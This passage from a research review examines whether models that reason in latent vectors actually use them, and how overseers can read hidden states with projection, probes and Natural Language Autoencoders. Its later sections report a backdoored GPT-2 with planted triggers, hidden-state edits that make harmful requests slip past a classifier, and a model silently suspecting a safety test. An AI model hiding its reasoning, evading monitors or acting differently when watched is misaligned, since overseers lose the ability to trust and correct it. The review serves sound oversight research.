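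CoLT averaged 79.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 75.7% for written reasoning and 69.5% for direct answers from the same base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On one benchmark it cut generation time from 7.24 to 0.32 seconds. The largest accuracy gain was on a benchmark of questions about charts, where written reasoning scored 65.1% and CoLT scored 74.7%. Two other open models of similar size score over 86% on that benchmark, so the baseline looks poorly set up.

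In the ablation, adding only the second loss raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 63.6% to 69.3%, more than either of the other losses did alone. But the printed formula blocks the error signal from reaching the main model's vectors, so this loss could train only the small model, which Hu and colleagues then discard. Either the formula is wrong or something else produced the gain.

### The causal challenge

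A gain in accuracy doesn't show that a model used its latent tokens. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use them. If latent tokens carry visual reasoning, changing the input should change the tokens, and changing the tokens should change the answer.

For the first link, the researchers ran Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and Mirage on its maze problems, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity. Vectors at the same position were very similar whatever the image, question or type of task. They also grew more alike as the latent reasoning went on, by the second step in LVR and by the fifth in Monet. In Mirage, the vectors hardly differed from one another even at the first step. The hidden states behind ordinary written reasoning varied much more.

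For the second link, they replaced the vectors and measured accuracy again.

| Model and test | Its own vectors | One fixed vector | Random noise | Values near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, V* | 82.7% | 83.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Monet, HR-Bench-4K | 71.1% | 70.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Monet, MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.9% | 46.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Mirage after stage 1, mazes | 64.2% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.0% |
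| Mirage after stage 2, mazes | 77.0% | 77.2% | 76.2% | 35.5% |

The only large drop came from vectors near zero, which made the model repeat itself. Random noise is just as uninformative but lowered the score by less than a point, so the larger drop probably came from disrupted generation rather than lost information.

Li, Chen and colleagues then wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about different attributes of the image regions used in V* questions. Monet answered 77% correctly when given the image, but with only its latent tokens it did worse than models that guessed from the question text.

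This last test is the weakest. If a question asks about the colour of a mug, good latent tokens might record only the colour. Monet had also never learned to answer without an image. High similarity isn't conclusive either, because vectors can share a large common component and still differ in important ways. The replacement test doesn't depend on how much the tokens record or how similar they are, and its result is the hardest to explain in another way.

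Other groups have also found that replacing latent visual tokens with uninformative ones can leave accuracy nearly unchanged. Viveiros and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement on LVR, Monet and two similar models, ILVR and LanteRn. For every model and benchmark, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within two points of the original. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that accuracy changes by at most one point when LVR's tokens are missing, noisy or swapped with those of another example.

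### Describing the picture in words

Li, Chen and colleagues also built a text-only alternative, CapImagine. They took Monet's 125,000 training examples and had a small vision-language model describe what each helper image showed, such as the contents of an enlarged region or a highlighted number in a table. They then removed examples with ambiguous questions or faulty reasoning and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 17,000.

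| Model | V* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 45.8% |
| Monet | 83.3% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 46.9% |
| Monet, trained on the same 17,000 examples | 79.6% | 70.7% | 67.9% | not tested |
| CapImagine | 85.9% | 74.1% | 70.7% | 54.8% |
| CapImagine, with a placeholder instead of descriptions | 82.7% | 74.1% | 69.8% | 53.5% |

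The introduction gives CapImagine's lead over Monet as 4.0% on HR-Bench-8K and 4.9% on MME-RealWorld-Lite, but the scores in the table differ by 2.7 and 7.9 points. The 7.9-point lead is probably too large. Guo and colleagues measured 51.2% for Monet on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which would reduce the lead to 3.6 points, and their score for the original Qwen model is the same as Li, Chen and colleagues'.

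The last row of the table shows that the model still beat Monet on three of the four benchmarks when the researchers replaced each description with a single placeholder token. The descriptions added about three points on V* and five on jigsaws, but at most 1.3 on the other three benchmarks in the table. Cleaner data and simpler training therefore account for much of the model's lead over Monet. Cleaner data alone didn't help Monet, which gives more reason to doubt its latent tokens than to favor imagining in words.

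CapImagine does use its written descriptions. When another model rewrote them to point to a wrong answer, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. But this test is harsher than the one used on Monet, because misleading text pushes a model towards a particular mistake, while a fixed vector only withholds information.

Although it reasons in text, CapImagine was about as fast as Monet on V*. DeepEyes, which uses a software tool to enlarge parts of the real image, took nearly twice as long but scored higher on V* (90.0%) and HR-Bench-8K (72.6%). Looking at the image again may be more useful for finding small details than imagining it in words or vectors.

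Li, Chen and colleagues don't reject latent reasoning in general. They describe CapImagine as a probe rather than the best solution, and accept that words are a coarse way to record a picture.

### Why the models ignore their vectors

Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data, because LVR, Monet and LanteRn learn mainly from helper images that are crops of the original. The original already contains everything in the crop, so the vectors add no information. Even correct vectors, computed from the true crop, gave no consistent improvement. A LanteRn model trained with uninformative pause tokens scored 79%, the same as one that received correct vectors.

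They then changed the data so the vectors would matter. When they blacked out the relevant part of the input image, a newly trained LanteRn model scored 75% with correct vectors and about 60% with replacements. They also made a more realistic puzzle from Tetris-like shapes. The model sees a shape before and after a rotation and must choose the picture that shows a third shape rotated the same way. The helper image demonstrates the rotation.

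| Source of the vectors | Accuracy on the rotation puzzle |
|---|---|
| Correct vectors from the helper image | 86% |
| The model's own vectors | 33% |
| Random noise | 26% |
| Pause tokens, in a separately trained model | 34% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With better training data, the model learned to use good vectors but not to generate them. The vectors it generated were no better than pause tokens and were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next.

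Making the vectors more varied doesn't ensure that accuracy depends much on them either. Guo and colleagues designed MVH, a method whose targets combine averages over the whole image with the patches most relevant to the question. Its vectors had an average similarity of 0.68 across examples, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for Monet and ILVR, and MVH was the most accurate of the latent methods they compared. Replacing the vectors still changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points in any of their models.

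The latent format did help with some questions, however. Guo and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly only with latent tokens. They then removed the latent vectors but kept the special tokens that open and close latent mode. In most MVH and ILVR settings, the models still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly. The opening and closing tokens seem to act as a learned cue that changes how the model answers. An ordinary prompt or a placeholder might have the same effect.

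### Methods built to pass the tests

*Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* proposes adjusting the latent visual vectors separately for each question before the model answers. After the adjustment, the model attends more to these vectors than to the original image when generating its answer. High attention doesn't prove that a vector affected the answer. The optimisation also delays the answer.

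*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead improves the supervision. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards LVR for its answers but doesn't specify what the vectors should contain. ReaLVR, the paper's method, lets the model generate its own vectors and trains them to resemble the relevant part of the image more than parts of unrelated images. It puts more weight on the positions that receive more attention from the correct answer than from the model's wrong answers.

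The vectors became far more responsive to changes in the image. When the researchers edited an image, for example by changing the colour of a mug, the average cosine distance between the old and new vectors was 0.13 to 0.34, compared with less than 0.0005 for LVR. Replacing the eight tokens that the answer attended to most lowered the probability of the correct answer by 11 points, from 70% to 59%, compared with four points for LVR. The vectors now have some influence on the answer, but the model can still answer most questions without them.

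ReaLVR averaged 63.7% on five benchmarks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 60.4% for LVR and 62.2% for Monet. Xiao and colleagues also trained a model with 235 billion parameters, by far the largest in this line of research. On three benchmarks, it scored only 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the original model did when answering directly, and some of that gain may come from the additional training.

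A more drastic solution is to block the other routes from the image to the answer. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) does this with a visual bottleneck during training, so it doesn't need helper images or boxes. Park and colleagues keep the restriction in place during use. Their model, CVRR, reads the image and question together through the first 20 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It then runs one layer repeatedly, updating the question's hidden states while rereading the image. Before answering, it deletes the image and every cached result that depends on it, so only the question's final hidden states can carry visual information.

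CVRR scored 81.2% on V*. Replacing its final states with those from an example with a different answer reduced accuracy to 14.0%. Under the same restriction, retrained versions of LVR, Monet and four other latent methods scored at most 39.8%, hardly more than a model given only the question text.

CVRR was bound to pass the swap test, because the swapped states were the model's only source of information about the image. *CALR* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring both that the answer rely on the latent states and that those states carry the reasoning from question to answer. The number of steps in CVRR is relevant to whether it meets the second requirement.

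| Steps | V* | MMVP, both questions in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trained layer) | 75.4% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 52.7% |

Most of the improvement on MMVP came with the first trained step, so that gain combines the effects of repetition and fine-tuning. Going from two steps to four added two points on MMVP and about five correct answers on V*. Removing the model's access to the image during the later steps lowered its V* score by 12 points, so the repeated layer does use the image in those steps, but the process looks more like careful perception than a chain of reasoning.

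CVRR's restriction makes the latent computation necessary, but it brings little practical gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with the image available throughout, scored 80.6% on V* and 52.0% on the MMVP pairs. A more convincing demonstration would have the model produce its own vectors for a task like the rotation puzzle and match the gain from correct vectors, which raise accuracy from 25% to 86%.

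## Testing whether latent steps do the work

Visual models that reason in latent tokens often give the same answers when experimenters replace those tokens with uninformative ones, and text models that reason in vectors may not depend on their latent steps either. A latent model can beat its baseline for other reasons. It has usually had more or different fine-tuning, and Coconut's training stages raised accuracy on ProsQA even when nothing replaced the deleted steps. The latent positions also let the model do more computation in parallel, as filler tokens do. Finally, the model may have learned a shortcut, a pattern in the data that predicts the answer without the intended reasoning. For example, if the correct option in a set of multiple-choice questions is usually C, a model can score well by favouring C.

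### Four tests, in order

One test compares the latent model with a second model that learns from the same data in the same stages, but has a learned pause token wherever the latent model has a vector. Both models have the same number of positions to compute in, but only the latent model feeds its vectors back as input. If they score the same, feeding vectors back brought no benefit. If the latent model scores higher, the feedback helped, though we can't tell from the score what the vectors contain.

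Ordinary fine-tuning is too weak a baseline. The baseline model has to be trained with pause tokens, because they change what a model learns. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* that, on a synthetic task, fine-tuning with pause tokens overwrote earlier learning only about a quarter as much as fine-tuning without them. Pause tokens placed between reasoning steps also raised mathematics scores by up to six points.

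The next test changes the vectors while the model solves a problem, without changing its weights. The experimenter can delete the vectors or replace them with zeros, random noise or an average vector from many other problems. If accuracy holds under every change, the model doesn't need its latent steps. A drop is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar input may disrupt the model without removing any useful information. *CALR* reports that deleting or randomising the vectors in a latent model called RoT cut its accuracy from 43% to 1%, but using one constant vector for every problem left it at 43%. RoT needed something familiar in those positions, but any information the vectors held about the specific problem made no difference to its accuracy.

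A transplant directly tests what the latent vectors contain. The experimenter records the vectors from one problem, predicts what answer they should produce in another, and inserts them while the model solves it. Suppose the model has to find the number of pens in 18 boxes of 24, which is 432, but receives the vectors from the same problem with 17 boxes. An answer of 408 would suggest that the vectors held the whole solution. An answer of 412 would suggest that they held 17 × 20 = 340 and that the model worked out 18 × 4 = 72 from the question. If the model still answers 432, its answer doesn't depend on what the vectors contain. Any other answer may only mean that the swap disrupted the model's computation.

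The last test uses problems on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. If accuracy holds on these problems but a transplant lowers it, the vectors are probably carrying the reasoning. Researchers should run the same test on a model with a written chain, because any fine-tuned model can pick up a shortcut. It is also useful to change the input in ways that leave the correct answer the same. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, found latent models generally less robust to such changes than models that write out their reasoning.

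### Swapping thoughts between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five Coconut vectors. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and swapped either the vectors or the written chains of thought between questions.

| Model | Written chain: accuracy before and after | Answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before and after | Answers changed |
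|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

The vectors had some effect, since swapping them changed up to 23% of the answers, but the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. The drop in accuracy from swapping written chains may overstate how much reasoning they carried. A written chain often contains the answer, so a swapped one can give the model the wrong letter, and two models' accuracy fell to about the 25% expected from guessing. The identical 75.2% for Llama 2 and the much newer Qwen 2.5 may be a copying error.

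A more serious limitation is that the models had learned to use their vectors on ProntoQA's logic puzzles, not on MMLU. The swap therefore shows only that the vectors contributed nothing useful to a task the models had not been trained on, which is a weaker result than the paper's conclusion that latent tokens are "uninterpretable placeholders".

Zhang and colleagues also shifted hidden states so that a harmful request would look harmless to a simple classifier. With Llama 3 8B, this changed the output as intended in 50% of cases when they shifted the written chain and 5% when they shifted the latent vectors. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 12% and 10%. The same limitation applies here. A written chain usually has far more than five positions, so the edits to it were probably larger in total.

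To test for shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on MMLU questions, after arranging for about 75% of the correct answers to be C. On a balanced test, C made up about 70% of the model's wrong answers, compared with about 30% after training on unaltered questions. They also trained Llama on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and gave each training question a background passage about its correct answer. This model scored nearly 100% when the test questions had such a passage, 13% when they had none, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

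Errors that followed a misleading passage rose from 20% after the first epoch, when all the reasoning was still in words, to nearly 100% after the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the latent tokens introduced then, but they didn't train a comparison model on written chains throughout, so a second pass through the same data could have strengthened the shortcut even without latent tokens. The experiments show that Coconut doesn't protect a model from shortcuts, but not that it makes them worse.

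### Removing thoughts from matched models

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* includes the comparisons missing from the swap study. The researchers trained small models on ProsQA and GSM8K with Coconut, with CODI, and with pause tokens in Coconut's stages. They also trained a version of Coconut that sometimes drew examples from other stages. After training, they deleted the six latent positions and measured accuracy again.

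| Training method | GPT-2, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |

The deletions confirm that solving ProsQA hardly requires the latent steps. On arithmetic, deleting them lowers accuracy a lot, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much they contribute to the reasoning. Deleting Llama's pause tokens cut accuracy by 23 points, even though their input vectors are the same for every problem. GPT-2's accuracy fell to 7.7%, below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues got by training on answers alone. At least part of that drop must come from disrupting a model trained with the extra positions.

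The mixed version may have improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without vectors because it went back to writing out its steps, which it had probably learned from training examples with fully written chains. An experimenter can check for this by reading the text that a model produces after its vectors are removed.

The researchers also tried restoring vectors instead of deleting them. They ran a model on one problem and then on another with a different answer. During the second run, they put back the first problem's hidden states at chosen positions. The measure of success was

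recovery = 1 − D_restored / D_changed

where D is the distance between the model's predictions and those it made on the first problem. If switching problems gives a distance of 2.0 and restoring the thoughts reduces it to 0.5, recovery is 0.75. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts recovered nothing, while restoring the question's hidden states recovered much of the original behaviour. On GSM8K, restoring all the thoughts together worked very well for GPT-2 with either Coconut or CODI. With Llama it still worked for CODI but had almost no effect for Coconut, even though deleting Coconut's vectors had cost 21 points.

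In a third experiment, the researchers identified the directions within each vector that most affected the model's error on the answer. Deleting those directions lowered accuracy on arithmetic, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, deleting them didn't lower accuracy, but amplifying them by a large factor changed more answers than amplifying random ones. The researchers conclude that models use their thoughts to varying degrees, so the thoughts shouldn't be classed as simply used or unused. The arithmetic results support this well. The ProsQA result is weaker evidence, because an extreme change to a vector can alter an answer that doesn't normally depend on that vector.

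### A chess model before and after reinforcement learning

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) ran a wider set of replacements on a chess model based on Qwen3-14B. The model first learned to write a five-part analysis of a position and then a move. Training then replaced the first two parts with four vectors, and reinforcement learning followed. The table shows how often the model chose a legal move. The last two columns come from a larger test of the final model.

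| What filled the four positions | Before reinforcement learning (100 boards) | After (100 boards) | After (1,000 boards) | Outputs in a valid format (1,000 boards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% | 56.7% | 100% |
| One average vector | 48% | 58% | 56.5% | 100% |
| Noise of normal size | 48% | 60% | 55.5% | 100% |
| Nothing (positions deleted) | 44% | 57% | 54.7% | 100% |
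| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% | 83.3% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% | 19.0% |

The content of the vectors made no measurable difference, before or after reinforcement learning. The vectors were almost the same on every board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992. Deleting them hurt performance slightly, but the effect was statistically significant only in the larger test.

Replacement with zeros or padding tokens mostly stopped the model from producing a readable answer, so the collapse with zeros is weak evidence about the model's chess ability. Only 19% of the outputs with zeros had a valid format, but about 59% of those contained a legal move, slightly more than normal. With padding tokens, 55% of the validly formatted outputs contained a legal move.

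Before choosing a move, the model still wrote the other three parts of its analysis, on captures, threats and possible improvements, and it may have worked out everything it needed there. The discarded parts, on king safety and checks, may not have helped much even when written out, and nobody tested this by swapping the written versions between boards. The model also matched a chess engine's preferred move only 9% to 10% of the time at every stage, so it showed little skill for the vectors to support.

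Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning helped mainly by shaping the model's weights during training. The replacements can't establish that, because the study has no model that went through the same stages with pause tokens. The closest comparison is a model that went through reinforcement learning with fully written reasoning. 52% of its moves were legal, compared with 61% for the latent model in the main test. But the two models differed in learning rate and length of training, and each result comes from a single run.

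### Vectors that can be steered

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, using Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They found that a linear conversion could make the vectors closely match the hidden states behind written steps. They also measured how often different changes altered the answer.

| Change | Answers altered |
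|---|---|
| Delete all the vectors | 10.7% |
| Delete all but the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early vector towards one associated with an answer | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early vector in the direction that favours a chosen answer | 24.1% |
| Insert the vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written chain from another problem | 95.0% |

The edits show that a well-chosen change to one vector can steer the model. The same method might also work on a pause token or a word in the question, but Chang and colleagues didn't test either. The rest of the table supports the sceptics. Almost 90% of the answers stayed the same without any vectors, and a transplant changed only one answer in 40. Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe the transplant as transferring a reasoning plan, because it scored 48% on a "directional" measure that they don't define, compared with 30% for written chains.

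Chang and colleagues then used what they had learned to adjust the vectors during normal use, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points for every model and benchmark. One adjustment follows the gradient of the correct answer, which wouldn't be available in deployment. For Qwen3-8B with Coconut, the scores from the search for the best settings are identical to the final test scores, although the search was supposed to use separate validation problems. If the search used the test problems, that model's reported gains are too high. This wouldn't explain the other models' gains, because they kept the same settings for those models.

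### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that models almost always give the same answers to logic problems without their latent steps. On tasks where the steps were necessary, researchers could recover the expected reasoning from the vectors for up to 65% to 93% of correct answers. *SCIT* (2026) found a similar split by transplanting cached states. The latent steps controlled the answer in a 1-billion-parameter arithmetic model, but in an 8-billion-parameter model that answered questions about relations, the prompt controlled it and none of the six latent steps did.

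Even on arithmetic, a model may use its vectors for only some problems. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) added strong noise to the reasoning. Accuracy with a written chain fell almost to zero, but a Coconut model based on Llama still solved about 20% of GSM8K, down from 34%. It probably solved most of those problems without much help from the vectors.

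The training method also matters. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) found that Coconut's vectors for different problems became nearly identical after two steps in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in which Chang and colleagues found meaningful content. The model does use the vectors produced by the paper's own method, since removing them at test time lowered scores by 6.5 to 9.1 points. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% with no latent reasoning, but only 45.3% with latent vectors when it skipped the training stage that builds them properly.

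Latent steps may lose useful content at a particular point in training. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracked how responsive a GPT-2 Coconut model's reasoning was during training. Chains of a given length lost their responsiveness either when their last written step became latent or one stage earlier. Written reasoning scored about 0.7 throughout. A developer who saves the model at every stage could see when this happens.

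The studies also differ in what they count as evidence. Kshirsagar discusses *Switch*, a latent mathematics model whose developers tested it only on problems it had already solved with its latent steps. Replacing the latent vectors with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33%, deleting them lowered it by 19 points, and random noise lowered it by 9.5. Zeros also did the most harm in the chess model, followed by deletion and then noise. *Switch*'s developers concluded that the latent step contributes to the model's answers, while Kshirsagar concluded that the content of the vectors doesn't matter. Because *Switch* was tested only on solved problems, any changed answer lowered its accuracy. In the MMLU swaps, answers changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so the average barely moved.

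Chang and colleagues treat resemblance to written steps and sensitivity to edits as signs of reasoning. The sceptical studies test whether the model needs the particular vectors it produced. A vector can pass the weaker tests and fail this one, which explains why Chang and colleagues' transplant result fits well with the MMLU swaps. The best evidence that latent steps contribute to the answer comes from CODI on school arithmetic, where deleting the thoughts hurts performance and restoring them brings back the original behaviour in both small models. None of these studies shows the same for a larger model with a matched pause-token control.

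### Controls for a new claim

The replacements and transplants need no retraining, so a developer can run them first and train the comparison models only if the vectors seem to matter. Anyone claiming that a new model reasons in its latent steps should report at least the following.

| Control | What to report |
|---|---|
| The same training stages with pause tokens, and again with nothing in place of the deleted steps | Accuracy over several training runs |
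| Deletion, an average vector and noise of normal size | Accuracy, the share of answers that change, and the share of outputs in a valid format |
| Vectors from a similar problem with a known answer | How often the model gives the answer that the transplanted vectors predict |
| The same changes made to pause tokens and to a written chain | The same figures, with the number of positions changed |
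| A task on which the likely shortcut fails | Accuracy for the latent, pause-token and written-chain models |
| Any text the model writes after its latent steps | Whether that text contains the reasoning, and whether the model writes more of it when the vectors are missing |

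## Translating hidden states into words

An intervention can show that a latent step affects the answer without revealing what the step contains. To read the step, an overseer can look up the words closest to the hidden state, check the state for one chosen property, or have another model describe it in sentences. Methods that can express more about the state are harder to verify.

### Projecting a state onto the vocabulary

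Vocabulary projection, often called the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to a hidden state that the model wouldn't otherwise convert into a word:

token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

where h is the hidden state, "norm" rescales it and W is the output layer's matrix. The method needs no training.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* gives an example from a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut. In the problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The model produces seven hidden states, feeds the first six back as continuous thoughts, and correctly answers 70.

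| Hidden state | Most likely token | Other numbers in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer marker | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30 | −20, 20 |
| 3 | End-of-text marker | None |
| 4 | Answer marker | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 7.0, 44 |
| 6 | Answer marker | 30 |
| 7 | 70 | 74 |

The first state contains the numbers to multiply and the second contains their product. The fourth and fifth do the same for the sudokus, and 30 reappears just before the final sum. This is easy to see for someone who knows the solution, but other readers would have to guess which numbers matter and how they combine, because the states rarely contain signs such as "+" or "×".

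The researchers automated the search by looking for complete known solutions among the ten most likely tokens at each state. In this model, they found the reference solution for 54% of correct answers. The share rose to 65% when they accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when a step's input numbers could also come from the question. For the other three models, the share was 65% to 71% when numbers from the question were allowed and 8% to 17% when they weren't. Solutions taken from other problems matched at most 8% of the time, so searching many tokens doesn't by itself explain the high figures.

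They also developed a method for problems with no known solution. It proposes a calculation that would produce the number in a state, changes one number in the question, and checks whether the state changes to match. If Carmen had solved six crosswords, for example, 30 should become 60. The researchers tried three such changes per step. They verified a full chain for 67% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when all three had to succeed, and 93% when one was enough. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so failing to find a chain is a warning that the answer may be wrong. The rate was also up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B.

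Both Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors are readable. A readable number doesn't prove that latent reasoning produced it. *Scratchpad Thinking* describes CODI as alternating between steps that store numbers and steps that calculate with them, but *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found a similar alternation in models trained without CODI's method, including one that reasons in text. A version with pause tokens, which doesn't feed hidden states back, contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI did.

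Projection can also work on much larger models. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a code that shifts each letter by 13 places, and used projection to translate the reasoning from the hidden states. That model still reasoned in words, though, so its hidden states may be easier to read than continuous thoughts.

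### Reading between loops

Projection is easy to apply in looped models. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) point out that every loop ends at the point in the network where the model normally produces its output. In six of the eight models they read after each loop, 76% to 89% of the answer tokens were already settled after the first loop. This readout shows the word the model is about to write, which may reveal little about the reasoning behind it.

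In Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model of Geiping and colleagues, tokens settled more gradually, with 90% fixed only by loop 8 to 11 of 16. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) read Huginn's hidden states both by direct projection and by first passing them through the model's output layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports that the two readouts disagreed systematically and gave little evidence of a readable chain of thought.

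Wang and Reid used a stronger form of projection that allows for the processing still to come. From 1,000 prompts, they estimated the average effect that a small change in an early state has on a later one. This gives a matrix J, and the readout becomes

token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

One prompt given to Ouro was about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", without naming Italy. The lens could carry "Italy" forward within a loop but not into the next, although the states on both sides of the boundary contained it. In Huginn, the lens worked over only about two loops.

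The failure could easily mislead an overseer. When Wang and Reid aimed the lens at the end of Ouro's last loop, it produced only punctuation for the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop found meaningful content from the second loop onwards. An empty readout may therefore reflect the lens's limited range rather than an empty state.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that tests hidden states for one property. The simplest kind computes

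probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. It costs almost nothing to run and can detect properties that have no single word. Researchers have tried probes on both latent and looped models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), for instance, studies whether probes on an Ouro model can predict a correct answer before the model gives it.

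In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) used a probe to look for hidden bad intentions. Ramjee trained GPT-2 on short moral dilemmas, using Coconut's staged training, and planted two trigger tokens. With the first trigger, the training chains considered deception and harm but ended in a moral answer. When the second trigger was also present, the answer was immoral. The model gave moral answers 92% of the time with the first trigger alone, 94% with the second alone and 12% with both.

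The probe learned to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. Ramjee then tested it on prompts with only the first trigger and prompts with neither, which lead to similar answers. The probe was right 89.4% of the time on the first latent vector but only 58.3% on the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something harmful early and then suppresses it.

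However, the probe may simply have learned to detect traces of the first trigger, which fade over later vectors, rather than harmful reasoning. In both training and testing, the two groups differ in whether the prompt contains that trigger. Adding a third token that has no effect on the model's behaviour would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

A probe detects only what its developer thought to look for, whereas a Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) gives an open-ended description of a hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. "Activation" is another name for a hidden state. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and in an NLA the compressed form is English text.

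Training works as follows.

1. The developer runs text through the target model and records hidden states from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way up. Each state h is scaled to length 1.
2. The first module, the verbalizer, is a copy of the target model. It receives h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. The second module, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model cut off after the chosen layer. It reads only z and produces a vector ĥ.
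4. The error is |h − ĥ|². The reconstructor learns to reduce it directly, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean state)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

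The error does not reward sentences for being readable or true. When both modules started as copies of the target model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each state, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to this initial style.

### Unstated awareness of tests

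Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one run of a safety test, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader read the NLA's description of each. They flagged a response if any of its 50 descriptions indicated awareness of a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those 10 the model never stated this awareness. Only on the blackmail test did the model state it in more than 5% of responses.

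Results just above the 5% line are weak evidence. With 50 descriptions per response, a false alarm on one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses. The researchers also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

Three further checks support the overall pattern. The flagged share was higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose when the researchers steered the model's hidden states towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered them away from it. It stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations that they rewrote to be more realistic. They recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

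NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to a Russian-speaking user, even before the prompt gave any obvious clue. The researchers then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. In another experiment, automated auditors investigated a model with a planted hidden motive. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, auditors with an NLA and no training data found the motive in 12% of runs, while those using the other tools almost never found it.

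### Why a good reconstruction isn't proof

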